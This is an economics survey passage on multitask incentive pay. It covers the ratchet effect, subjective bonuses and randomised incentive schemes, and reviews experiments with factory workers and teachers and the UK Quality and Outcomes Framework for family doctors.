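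Paying each manager 0.2 per cent of profit would remove all of these temptations, and at a profit of £10 million it would cost the same £20,000. A manager who moved £200,000 of profit from one year to another would gain £400 in one year and lose £400 in the other, and the gamble would cost the second manager £1,200 on average. This works only if the rate stays the same from year to year, because a temporarily high rate would give managers a reason to shift profit into the period before it ends.

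In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) analyse an agent who can gamble with output at no cost. A contract deters this only if no gamble that leaves average output unchanged makes the agent better off on average. When the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal can't impose large penalties, the most profitable such contract is linear. They extend the same logic to agents who can shift output over time.

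Some models also favor thresholds. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) study fund managers who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. They find that, under quite general conditions, the best contract pays a fixed sum if the portfolio's return exceeds a threshold. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a scheme with two levels of pay can come close to the ideal outcome in a one-task model. Holmström and Milgrom objected that the principal would need very precise knowledge of the agent's preferences, beliefs and technology to design such a scheme, and that small errors could make it perform badly. A constant rate is less sensitive to these errors, which is a large part of its appeal.

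### Targets that rise after success

A target based on last year's result can also reward managers for delaying profit. Suppose a manager earns a bonus whenever profit is higher than the year before. Last year's profit was £10 million, and the division is on course for £12 million this year and £11 million next year. If the manager reports those profits as they are, he gets one bonus. If he shifts £1 million of this year's profit into next year, he reports £11 million and then £12 million, and gets two bonuses.

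Agents hold back when good performance brings a tougher standard in the next period, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Soviet planning is the classic case. The food company H.J. Heinz once paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. According to Baker and colleagues, the managers delivered consistent growth by manipulating the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. At Dun & Bradstreet, which sold credit reports, salespeople earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than in the previous year. The company faced lawsuits in 1989 alleging that its salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to persuade them to buy more.

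The ratchet also limits how far a principal can correct a fixed price by revising it. If the shirt workshop cuts its piece rate whenever the sewers earn a lot, they will learn to work slowly. A promise never to cut the rate restores their incentive to work fast, but it also commits the owner to keep paying that rate, whatever faults the measure has.

### Adding a supervisor's judgement

A supervisor who watches a mechanic work may be able to tell which repairs were necessary, even if nobody could prove it in court. Many firms therefore combine pay based on a measure with a bonus based on a supervisor's judgment. Lincoln Electric is famous for its piece rates, but Baker and colleagues report that in a typical year half of a worker's pay there came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as cooperation, innovation and dependability.

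The supervisor doesn't have to be perfect for this to help. Suppose the mechanic can also flatter the supervisor, and that flattery raises his rating as much as useful work does and is as burdensome to him. The rating is then as distorted as the commission, and using either alone achieves half of the attainable surplus. A scheme that pays for both measures, each at a third of the value of useful work, achieves two-thirds, because useful work raises both measures while unnecessary repairs raise only the commission and flattery raises only the rating.

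Favouritism is harder to deal with. If a supervisor gives friends high ratings whatever they do, the bonus gives neither the friends nor anyone else a reason to work. Baker and colleagues leave supervisor bias to later research. They model a different weakness, which is that the firm can break its promise to pay the bonus. A court can check how many repairs a mechanic billed but not whether he was cooperative, so a firm that wants to save money can always claim that he wasn't.

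The firm will keep its promise only if the mechanic's trust is worth more to it than the bonus. Suppose it has promised him £5,000 for a good year. Suppose also that, after paying such bonuses, it earns £1,000 a year more with his trust than it could with the commission alone. Breaking the promise would save the firm £5,000 now but lose it £1,000 in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, those losses are worth £10,000 today, so the firm pays the bonus.

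Now suppose that the firm finds a better formula for the commission, which reduces the advantage of trust to £400 a year. The future losses are then worth only £4,000, and the firm would rather keep the £5,000. The mechanic can work this out too, so the promise no longer motivates him. If no smaller bonus is worth offering, the firm has to rely on the improved commission. It is then £600 a year better off than with the old commission alone, but £400 a year worse off than when it had the old commission and his trust. The published version of the paper, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), states more generally that a sufficiently good objective measure can make every subjective bonus unworkable, including one that would have achieved the ideal outcome.

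Better measurement can also have the opposite effect, allowing the firm to credibly promise a larger subjective bonus. If the firm's only alternative to a trusting relationship is barely profitable, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable without making breaking its promise much more attractive to the firm.

Baker and colleagues also consider a firm that uses its judgement to set the rate of pay for measured performance after seeing the results. Everyone knows how the firm measures performance, but the contract leaves the reward partly open, so a supervisor can pay less for results that came from a distortion. This too depends on trust, and in the model the firm does best to guarantee part of the rate in advance, because a smaller discretionary payment is less tempting to withhold.

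### Keeping the agent guessing

A principal can also be deliberately vague about which measures will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in the assessment of English health service organisations for the same reason.

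Ederer and colleagues examine when this works. In their model, an agent has two tasks and finds one somewhat easier, but the principal doesn't know which. The principal can measure both tasks and wants a balance between them. If both pay equally, the agent does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would solve the problem if the principal knew which task that was. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't reveal it, because a contract that pays extra for one task appeals even more to an agent who finds that task easy than to one who finds it hard.

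*Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009), an earlier draft, contains the simplest random scheme. The principal tosses a coin to decide which of the two tasks to pay for, and the agent has to do the work without knowing the result. Suppose the chosen task pays £30 per unit. The agent has enough energy for 10 units of the easier task, and each unit of the other task takes 10 per cent more energy. Doing only the easier task earns either £300 or nothing, which is £150 on average. Doing equal amounts of both produces about 4.8 units of each and earns about £143 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk will give up some or all of the £7 difference in average pay for greater security, and the principal gets a more even balance of work across the two tasks.

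If the harder task takes twice as much energy, an equal division earns only £100, and the agent must dislike risk much more to choose it. An agent who doesn't mind risk will gamble on the easier task in either case.

An opaque scheme can outperform a transparent one only if the agent knows something about his own preferences that the principal doesn't, he is sufficiently averse to risk, and the principal's desire for balance outweighs the agent's preference between the tasks. Even then, it may not do better. Its advantage is greatest when the agent's preference is weak, his aversion to risk is strong, and the principal badly needs balance. Opacity also does better when luck has little effect on the two measures, or when the same luck affects both. In some extreme cases, the principal does almost as well as if she knew which task the agent preferred.

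Under the random scheme, the agent bears the risk from random error in the measures and, unless he balances his work perfectly, from the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent contract can always get the same total effort while exposing the agent to less risk. The principal therefore has to pay more to attract an agent to the random scheme, and gains from it only if the better balance is worth more than the extra wages.

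Opacity depends less on trust than a subjective bonus does. Ederer and colleagues also consider a principal who waits for the results and then chooses which of two announced pay formulas to apply. She will choose the cheaper one, which tends to put more weight on whatever the agent has neglected. Because the agent expects this, he has even more reason to balance his work.

These results assume that pay must follow a simple linear formula once the coin has landed. If contracts could be arbitrarily complex, a principal could get the same effort more cheaply without randomising, although few agents would understand the terms. Randomising also does not correct distortion within each measure. If unnecessary repairs raise both of the measures that might determine pay, a mechanic will sell them whichever one is chosen.

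Real vagueness also differs from a coin toss with known odds, because an agent told only that "several factors" will count has to guess. An agent who is confident in that guess may put all their effort into a single task.

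## Experiments with workers and teachers

To find out whether workers neglect unmeasured activity, a researcher has to measure it. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that an employer with accurate records of quality could pay for quality. A researcher therefore has to check the work much more thoroughly than an employer would find worthwhile, without letting the workers know. The experiments below also assign workers or schools to conditions at random, so differences in results are unlikely to reflect who volunteered for which kind of pay.

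### A bonus for quantity in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered factory workers a bonus for quantity while inspectors secretly recorded quality. An earlier version of the paper (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experiment involved 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province, who packed clocks and electronic devices or assembled small clock parts. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and kept no record of who had made which. The hired inspectors checked everything and recorded each worker's mistakes hour by hour.

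Each session lasted about three days. After a first round under normal conditions, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round the two groups swapped. The target averaged 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

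Workers produced 16 per cent more under the bonus than after the thank-you letter, and also made more mistakes. In the first working paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) report separate averages for factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage and those that normally paid by the piece. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number the worker could have made.

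| | Normal conditions | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat base wage (64 workers)** | | | |
| Units per hour | 68 | 89 | 117 |
| Defect rate | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Hours in which a worker reached the target | 8% | 51% | 87% |
| **Piece-rate base pay (62 workers)** | | | |
| Units per hour | 568 | 576 | 595 |
| Defect rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hours in which a worker reached the target | 15% | 23% | 31% |

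In the flat-wage factories, the defect rate was about a third higher under the bonus than after the thank-you letter. The paper's estimate is much larger, at 97 per cent, because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every observation. A change from no mistakes to one then counts as an enormous proportional increase. Hong and colleagues say that the size of the constant doesn't affect their results, but the simple averages better reflect what a factory's customers would have noticed.

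The model predicts a smaller response from workers who are already on a piece rate. Suppose a packer on a flat wage does 60 boxes an hour, and would need 10 pence to make one more box worth the effort at a pace of 80, or 20 pence at a pace of 85. A bonus of 10 pence a box takes her from 60 to 80. An otherwise identical packer who already earns 10 pence a box works at 80, and the same bonus takes her only to 85. The extra speed lowers quality, so the quality of her work falls less. This prediction requires an assumption that the basic multitask model doesn't need. Extra output must get harder at an increasing rate, and do so sharply enough compared with extra care. With the cost function in the earlier worked example, the bonus would have the same effect on both packers.

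The factory results fit the prediction but don't test it very well. The order in which workers got the bonus was random, but each factory had chosen its own form of base pay, and the piece-rate workers did quite different tasks, at several hundred units an hour. They also reached the target in fewer than a third of the hours when the bonus was on offer, whereas the prediction assumes that workers pass it. They may have kept up their quality partly because the bonus was out of reach.

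The estimate for these workers is also imprecise. Their defect rate rose by an estimated 31 per cent compared with normal conditions, with a margin of error of nearly 90 percentage points either way. That range includes both no loss of quality and a proportional loss as large as the one in the flat-wage factories. The 2013 abstract nevertheless claims "sharp evidence" of a trade-off and states that the bonus did not affect quality among piece-rate workers. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that the trade-off was statistically significant only for workers on a flat wage.

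The thank-you letter alone raised output in the flat-wage factories by about a fifth, with no statistically significant rise in mistakes in the regressions. These workers evidently had some room to speed up without becoming careless. Across all the factories, the bonus meant paying 40 per cent more for 16 per cent more output, which raised the labour cost of each unit by about a fifth, before counting the defects. Hong and colleagues were not looking for the most profitable scheme, and a firm would presumably choose a cheaper one.

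### Piece rates that improved quality

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found almost the opposite among temporary workers in Chicago, whom an agency had hired for two days to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. In the main comparison, 35 workers earned a flat $9 an hour and 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or about $10.60 an hour in total. The workers matched letters with address labels, added the right enclosures, and checked each address against a long list to prevent duplicates. Research staff who didn't know how each worker was paid then checked every envelope.

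The piece rate did not raise output. Workers on the flat wage packed 14 envelopes an hour and those on the piece rate packed 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But workers on the piece rate made fewer errors in the address list, 0.20 per envelope compared with 0.49 for those on the flat wage. This is surprising because workers in a hurry would be expected to neglect the list, which took time, earned them nothing, and went to the supervisor only at the end of the day.

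Critical errors, such as putting a letter in an envelope addressed to someone else, fell from 3.4 per hundred envelopes to 0.3. But error rates varied so widely among the flat-wage workers that one person who got almost every envelope wrong could account for nearly all of the difference. The improvement was still significant in a test based on ranks, which one extreme worker can't distort, but the evidence was weaker once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the day.

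Their explanation is that workers learn something about their employer from the pay scheme. A temporary worker doesn't know how carefully anyone will check the envelopes. An employer needs a system for tracking each person's work to pay a piece rate, and one that can track quantity cheaply can probably also track quality. A worker offered a piece rate may therefore conclude that careless work is likely to be discovered, and take more care. In this model, employers who are bad at monitoring pay a flat wage because keeping the necessary records would cost them too much.

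The researchers tested this reasoning in a laboratory with students at the University of California, San Diego. Some students acted as managers and others as workers. One manager in four could always detect poor quality and could offer a piece rate without losing points. The others could never detect it and lost 40 points if they offered a piece rate. Under a piece rate, a worker who was fast and careful earned 20 points from either kind of manager. A worker who was fast and careless earned 40 points from a manager who couldn't detect poor quality but only 10 from one who could. A fast worker could therefore expect to earn more by being careless, unless they thought the chance of having a manager who could detect poor quality was at least two-thirds.

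When a computer chose the pay scheme at random, workers could learn nothing about the manager from a piece rate. In the sessions with fixed roles, quality under these random assignments averaged 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 2 under the piece rate and 1.5 under flat pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. When managers chose the scheme themselves, vigilant managers offered a piece rate 72 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent of the time. Quality then averaged 1.8 under the piece rate and 1.3 under flat pay.

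This shows that people can draw the inference when the game is built around it, but not that the envelope packers did so. They might, for example, have been returning the favour of higher pay. To check this, the researchers ran a third experiment in which 27 workers who had expected between $9 and $18 an hour learned on arrival that they would get $18. Their output and accuracy did not differ significantly from those of 28 workers on $9. However, the estimated fall in address-list errors was about half as large as under the piece rate. With so few workers, the experiment can't rule out gratitude as part of the explanation.

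The signalling account would also explain why the Chinese workers behaved differently. They were regular employees who knew that their factories rarely inspected this work and couldn't trace defects to individual workers, so a one-day bonus gave them little reason to expect closer checks. If this is right, an employer who introduces piece rates without better monitoring may get good work at first and lose it as workers discover how little anyone checks.

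### Checking some of the work

An employer can create a real risk of discovery by checking a sample of the work. For *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) hired 60 student interns in Shenzhen to type survey questionnaires into a computer for a month. Two earlier rounds of checking had produced a correct version of the same data, so a program could find almost every mistake. For the first seven working days after training, the interns earned 50 yuan a day. They then switched to 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, less a fine for errors on days when a supervisor checked their work. Each day, supervisors checked half of the morning shift and a tenth of the afternoon shift, and the interns didn't know that the shifts were checked at different rates.

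After the switch to a piece rate, the error rate rose from 3.54 to 3.69 per cent in the lightly checked group and fell from 3.54 to 3.37 per cent in the closely checked group. Output rose in both, from 14,200 to 15,900 words a day under light checking and from 11,300 to 12,200 under close checking. Heywood and colleagues conclude that firms need not fear piece rates if they combine them with suitable monitoring.

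The changes in quality were tiny, but the fine was also very small. An intern who typed 50 questionnaires a day would earn 60 yuan before deductions. Cutting her error rate by one percentage point would save her 0.9 yuan if a supervisor checked her work. Her average saving would be 0.45 yuan if the chance of a check was one in two and 0.09 yuan if it was one in ten, whereas typing one more questionnaire would earn her 1.2 yuan. A larger fine might have had a much larger effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

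Everyone moved to the piece rate on the same day, so some of the rise in output may have come from practice. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because both had the same amount of practice. But all the closely checked interns worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. The closely checked group typed a fifth fewer words even before the piece rate began. Heywood and colleagues attribute this to the demotivating effect of monitoring, but the time of day or the atmosphere in each shift could also have contributed.

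Interns who found the work meaningful were faster and more accurate than the rest. This fits the idea of intrinsic motivation, although the researchers only asked about attitudes and did not vary them. They estimate that committed workers on a fixed wage with little checking would do about as well as uncommitted workers on a piece rate with close checking. An employer might therefore spend money on selecting staff instead of supervising them.

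Other experiments support the view that workers protect quality when someone can trace poor work to them. Tanjim Hossain and John List offered bonuses for quantity in one of the same Chinese factories, but for tasks where managers could observe quality, and Hong and colleagues note that quality did not fall. They also describe a trial at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which paid referees to submit their reports before a deadline. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knows who they are, got no worse, but their reports to the authors, who don't know, became slightly shorter. Heywood and colleagues cite a tree-thinning experiment in which piece rates raised output without lowering quality, and workers had to redo any sampled trees that fell below the standard.

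### Teachers paid by test scores

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya to examine whether teachers paid by results concentrate on the tests. For two years, teachers in a randomly chosen 50 of these schools could win prizes worth between about a fifth and two-fifths of a month's salary if their school did well in government exams. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the formula penalised a school for each pupil who didn't take the exam.

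More pupils took the rewarded exams and scores on them rose, but the gains did not last after the programme ended. Scores on exams that carried no reward did not rise. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more extra sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer concluded that teachers had put their effort into raising short-run scores and had done little to promote longer-term learning.

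Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report a much better outcome in rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. They compared 100 schools without bonuses with 200 in which teachers earned more as their pupils' average scores in maths and language improved. Half of the 200 schools based the bonus on the scores of each teacher's own pupils, and the other half on those of the whole school. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. A gain of 0.27 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science (by 0.11 standard deviations) and social studies (by 0.18), for which teachers got no bonus.

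Hong and colleagues list both trials as cases in which performance pay did not harm unrewarded results. This fits the less favourable reading of the Kenyan trial, because scores on the unrewarded exams neither rose nor fell. Coaching for the exam wasted some effort and made the schools look better than they were. There is no clear sign that it displaced other teaching, since most of it happened in extra sessions.

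The tests may explain part of the contrast. Kenyan teachers earned prizes for results in existing government exams, whose format they knew and could rehearse. The Indian researchers commissioned their own tests, which included some questions designed to check understanding and others taken more directly from the textbook, and pupils in bonus schools improved on both. In Baker's terms, the Indian measure was less distorted because it was harder to raise the score without teaching the subject.

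The bonuses also differed. The Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, so a teacher in a school far from winning had little reason to try. The Indian scheme paid for each additional point of improvement above a low threshold. Sharing the bonus doesn't seem to have mattered much in the first year, when Indian schools with group bonuses did about as well as those with individual ones. But these schools typically had only a few teachers, and sharing might weaken the incentive more in a larger school.

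The two studies also measured harm in different ways. The Kenyan comparison used a different test of what pupils had learned, while the most striking Indian result concerns different subjects. A child who reads better can understand more of a science test, even if the science teaching hasn't improved. The Indian gains in science and social studies are good for the pupils, but they are therefore weak evidence that teachers put as much effort as before into those subjects. Because the trials differ in test, bonus and country, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

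Paying pupils instead of teachers can also shift effort. Roland Fryer and Richard Holden studied a programme in Houston that paid children for mastering maths objectives. Hong and colleagues report that the programme had harmful side effects for low-achieving pupils but not for high-achieving ones. A class average can hide this kind of harm.

### Leaving part of the reward to judgement

In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) tested an alternative to piece rates in the laboratory. Each agent worked on two tasks, but a contract could cover only one. The principal could offer either a piece rate for that task or a bonus that the principal could later decide whether to pay. A selfish principal would never pay the bonus, and an agent who expected this would not work for it.

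Many principals paid substantial bonuses to agents who had worked hard on both tasks, and the agents anticipated this. Almost all agents on a piece rate neglected the second task. Most principals came to prefer the bonus, which produced much better results. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a firm keeps its promise only to preserve a valuable relationship. Fehr and Schmidt's result suggests that a sense of fairness can sometimes also lead people to keep their promises. But principals in the laboratory could see exactly how much effort each agent had put into both tasks, and a real supervisor often can't.

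Kathrin Manthei and Dirk Sliwka studied a retail bank whose branch managers evaluated their staff subjectively. In some branches, the bank gave managers access to objective measures of each employee's performance. Profits rose, mainly for products with low profit margins and in larger branches, where managers have less time to watch each employee. The experiment shows that managers who had been relying on their own impressions did better when they also had figures, but it doesn't show that judgement works better than measurement.

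In a trial reported in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2022) assigned teachers in a chain of private schools in Pakistan to a pay rise based on their pupils' test scores, a rise based on the head teacher's evaluation, or a flat rise. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by about the same amount, but only the pay based on test scores harmed pupils' social and emotional development. This result is closer to what opponents of test-based pay had predicted than the Kenyan and Indian results are, and the researchers found it because they measured more than academic performance.

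### Effects that take longer to appear

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that the bonus caused the extra defects in the Chinese flat-wage factories. But the bonus lasted one working day, and the letter told workers so. They had no time to discover shortcuts and no reason to fear that a good day would lead to a higher target. Managers also had no time to notice the defects and respond. In a permanent scheme, the damage could be larger or smaller, depending on whether workers or managers adapt faster.

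Muralidharan continued the Indian experiment for five years and found that the gains kept growing in schools with individual bonuses, while schools with group bonuses did less well. But an independent team ran the tests throughout, which made it hard for teachers to cheat, and few ordinary schemes have this protection. Evidence of teachers altering answers comes mainly from test records.

Most of these experiments also prevent people from choosing their pay scheme. The Chicago agency, for instance, assigned applicants to a scheme before telling them the pay, and nobody then turned the job down. This makes the comparison fair, but a firm that advertises piece rates will attract different applicants from one that offers a fixed wage. In Shenzhen, 77 per cent of the interns said afterwards that they preferred the piece rate, and those who had earned more were more likely to say so. A permanent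 scheme might therefore attract faster workers and put off people who would have done valuable work that the scheme does not reward.

Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in Rwanda by randomising twice. They first varied the contract advertised to new primary-school teachers across local labour markets, and then, once the teachers had started, varied the contract they actually worked under. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort alone, and by 0.20 including its effect on who applied. The study found no evidence that performance pay attracted worse teachers. But the Rwandan contract also rewarded attendance, lesson preparation and classroom practice, so the result is weak evidence about who would apply for a job that paid for test scores alone.

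## Before-and-after studies of payment and reporting schemes

Governments and large employers usually introduce a pay scheme everywhere on the same day rather than assigning it at random, so researchers have to compare what people did before and after. This makes causes harder to establish than in an experiment. But the schemes involve large sums and last for years, which gives people time to learn the rules.

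### How the comparison works

A hypothetical clinic checked the blood pressure of 50, 55 and 60 per cent of its patients in the three years before a scheme began to pay for these checks. If that trend had continued, the figure would have been 70 per cent in the scheme's second year. If the clinic actually reached 78 per cent, a researcher would attribute 8 points of the 18-point rise to the scheme. The share of patients given foot examinations, which the scheme did not pay for, rose from 40 to 44 to 48 per cent over the same three years, then reached 53 per cent in the scheme's second year instead of the projected 56. The researcher would count this as a shortfall of 3 points, even though the share was higher than before the scheme.

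The method assumes that the old trends would have continued without the scheme. This assumption is weak when a trend is steep, because a percentage cannot rise past 100 and researchers often have only three years of earlier data.

Comparing paid with unpaid activities helps to rule out other causes, since a new computer system would probably improve both. But if the scheme draws effort away from unpaid work, this comparison overstates the improvement in paid work. In the example, the scheme raises blood pressure checks 8 points above their trend and lowers foot examinations 3 points below theirs, so the difference between them is 11 points. Researchers therefore also need to compare each activity with its own earlier trend.

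### Paid and unpaid care in English general practice

In April 2004, the National Health Service began to pay family doctors throughout the UK under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, one of the largest schemes of its kind in the world. The scheme linked up to a quarter of a practice's income to 76 clinical indicators and 70 others covering organisation and patients' experience. Its designers chose so many indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities, broadly in line with the multitask model.

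For most indicators, a practice earned nothing until it had provided the care to 40 per cent of eligible patients. It then earned more points for each further patient until it reached an upper threshold, after which it earned no more. In 2007, a point was worth £125, adjusted for the number of patients and how common each disease was. Doctors could exclude patients if they judged the care unsuitable for them.

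In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 42 activities, 23 of them paid and 19 unpaid. They left out activities for which the medical evidence or the coding rules had changed substantially. They projected the trends from the three years up to March 2003 and compared the projections with what happened in the scheme's first and third years. They skipped the year before the launch, when practices already knew what the scheme would reward.

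| | Gap from projection, first year | Gap from projection, third year | Change between first and third years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tests and checks (17) | +14.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Unpaid tests and checks (9) | +0.3 | −5.6 | +6.3 |
| Paid prescribing and vaccination (6) | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing and vaccination (10) | −0.9 | −1.7 | +1.2 |

(Average percentages of eligible patients, in percentage points. The first-year gaps for unpaid care are not statistically significant.)

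The care that practices were paid for improved sharply in the first year and then levelled off. Most practices had passed the upper thresholds by then, so further improvement would have earned them nothing. Five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked. Among people with asthma, for example, the share with an up-to-date smoking record rose from 37 per cent in 2002–03 to 85 per cent in 2004–05. Some doctors must have started asking about smoking, while others may have been asking already and started writing down the answer.

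Care that earned no incentive payment kept improving, but more slowly than projected. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record rose from 46 per cent in 2002–03 to 78 per cent in 2006–07, below the projected 91 per cent. Drug treatment of osteoporosis rose from 45 to 59 per cent, below the projected 73 per cent. Doran and colleagues concluded that the scheme's improvements came at the expense of "small detrimental effects" on unpaid care.

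Even this modest conclusion depends heavily on the projections. Six of the 23 paid activities also fell significantly below their projected levels. Cholesterol testing for people with diabetes, for instance, reached 93 per cent against a projected 96. Practices had a financial reason to do these tests, so neglect of unpaid work can't explain the shortfall. More likely, improvement slowed as practices ran out of patients who were easy to reach.

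The same thing could have happened to unpaid care. Seven of the nine unpaid tests and checks fell significantly short, and for four of those seven, a patient counted if they had been tested at any time since diagnosis. A practice can raise such a figure quickly at first by testing patients who come in anyway, but the patients still untested may rarely visit. The statistical model allowed for the last few points being harder to gain, but it couldn't account for each test's practical limit.

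Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years of data to predict the third, and found only small errors. This supports forecasting one year ahead, but the main results depend on forecasts four years ahead. They acknowledge that they couldn't test whether the earlier trends would have continued, because the scheme began in all practices at once and left none for comparison.

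The timing also fits poorly with a simple account of effort substitution. Paid care improved most in the first year, when one would expect the most pressure on unpaid care, but unpaid care stayed on its existing trend until later. Practices may have handled the extra work at first with longer hours or more staff, and only gradually reorganised around the scheme. Computer prompts that reminded doctors about paid activities during consultations could have had a similarly gradual effect.

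An earlier study, *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* by Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009), found a clearer decline. It examined care for asthma, diabetes and heart disease at 42 practices in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. By 2007, the quality of care that the pay-for-performance scheme did not reward had fallen for patients with asthma and heart disease. Patients also reported that they were less likely to see the same doctor each time. This continuity of care had been steady until the scheme began in 2004, then dropped and stayed at the lower level. Patients' ratings of access to care and of how doctors treated them did not change significantly.

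Continuity of care, which the scheme did not measure, fell slightly, but the payments may not have been the only cause. The same 2004 contract allowed practices to hand over responsibility for care at night and at weekends, so doctors' working patterns were changing for other reasons.

### What the payments achieved

How much harm to unpaid care would be acceptable depends on how much the scheme improved the care it paid for. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. One year after payments began, the median paid activity was 6.1 points above its earlier trend. After three years it was only 0.7 points above, and 32 of the 72 activities with usable data showed no improvement over trend.

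The review reports a median shortfall in unpaid care of 1.9 points after three years. This figure comes from the same 19 activities as the result of Doran and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that result. It looks smaller partly because it is a median across both kinds of unpaid care, while most of the shortfall was in one kind, tests and checks.

Some unrewarded care seems to have benefited from the scheme. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which doctors also recorded more risk factors, and gave more advice on stopping smoking, for groups of patients who brought in no payment. In the multitask model, these tasks look like complements to the rewarded ones, because once a practice has trained its nurses to ask people with diabetes about smoking, asking everyone else takes little extra effort.

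The effects on health are uncertain. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8 per cent for conditions in the scheme relative to other admissions, but other health programmes were running at the same time. When researchers compared the UK with similar countries, deaths from conditions in the scheme had not fallen faster than expected.

There was also some gaming. Ho and colleagues report that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the payment target and systematically lower than readings taken at other times of the year. The people judged by the figures also recorded them, as with English targets for ambulances and emergency departments.

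### When the payments stopped

If doctors had provided more of some kinds of care only because of the payments, that care should decline once the payments stop. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), the first large study, found little sign of this. It used records from 644 practices to follow eight activities that the scheme had stopped rewarding in 2006 or 2011, and performance stayed generally stable. Among the six activities removed in 2011, the clearest decline was in cholesterol testing for people with heart disease, which fell 1.2 points below the expected level.

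But most of these activities still earned money indirectly. For example, the scheme no longer paid practices for measuring the blood pressure of people with diabetes, but it paid them for keeping it under control. It counted a patient with no reading as a failure, so practices had to keep measuring. Kontopantelis and colleagues stressed this limitation themselves.

Flu vaccination for people with asthma was a better test, because practices could claim no other payment for vaccinating about two-thirds of these patients. The scheme dropped it in 2006 after new evidence cast doubt on its benefits. Six years later, practices were still vaccinating about 79 per cent of these patients, almost the same share as before. Perhaps doctors had made it part of their routine, or patients had come to expect it. An editorial by Guthrie and Morales (2014), *What happens when pay for performance stops?*, summed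 up the position as "No evidence of serious harm so far".

Guthrie then worked on a study that did find large declines. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) studied 2,819 English practices, with more than 20 million patients, where payments for 12 activities stopped in 2014. Recorded performance fell for all 12 in the first year, but changed little for six activities that still earned payments. The largest drop was 62 percentage points, in the recording of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure.

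Doctors probably did not stop giving most of that advice overnight. They had earned the payment by entering a code in the patient's record, and could still talk about exercise without entering one. Laboratory tests are better evidence of changes in care because the results enter the record automatically. Thyroid testing among people with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points, and it is hard to see how a change in record-keeping could have caused that. Minchin and colleagues concluded that both recording and care had changed.

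The recorded share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol also fell by 11 percentage points. This fall is harder to interpret because the scheme counted patients without a recent test as uncontrolled. Fewer tests would therefore lower the figure even if nobody's cholesterol had risen.

Scotland provided a better comparison when it abolished the scheme in April 2016 to reduce paperwork and free doctors' time for patients. It kept collecting the data for three years, during which England continued the payments. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) used England to estimate what would have happened in Scotland had the payments continued. After three years, Scotland did significantly worse on 10 of the 16 activities they compared.

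The size of the decline varied with how each activity was recorded. Completed care plans for people with serious mental illness, which a doctor recorded by ticking a box, fell by 40 points relative to England. Foot screening for people with diabetes, another tick-box measure, fell by 23 points. Blood pressure control fell by 10 to 19 points, depending on the condition and the target. Blood sugar control, which depends on laboratory results, fell by only 2 to 5 points. The differences for flu vaccination and for drugs to prevent blood clots were smaller than 4 points and not statistically significant.

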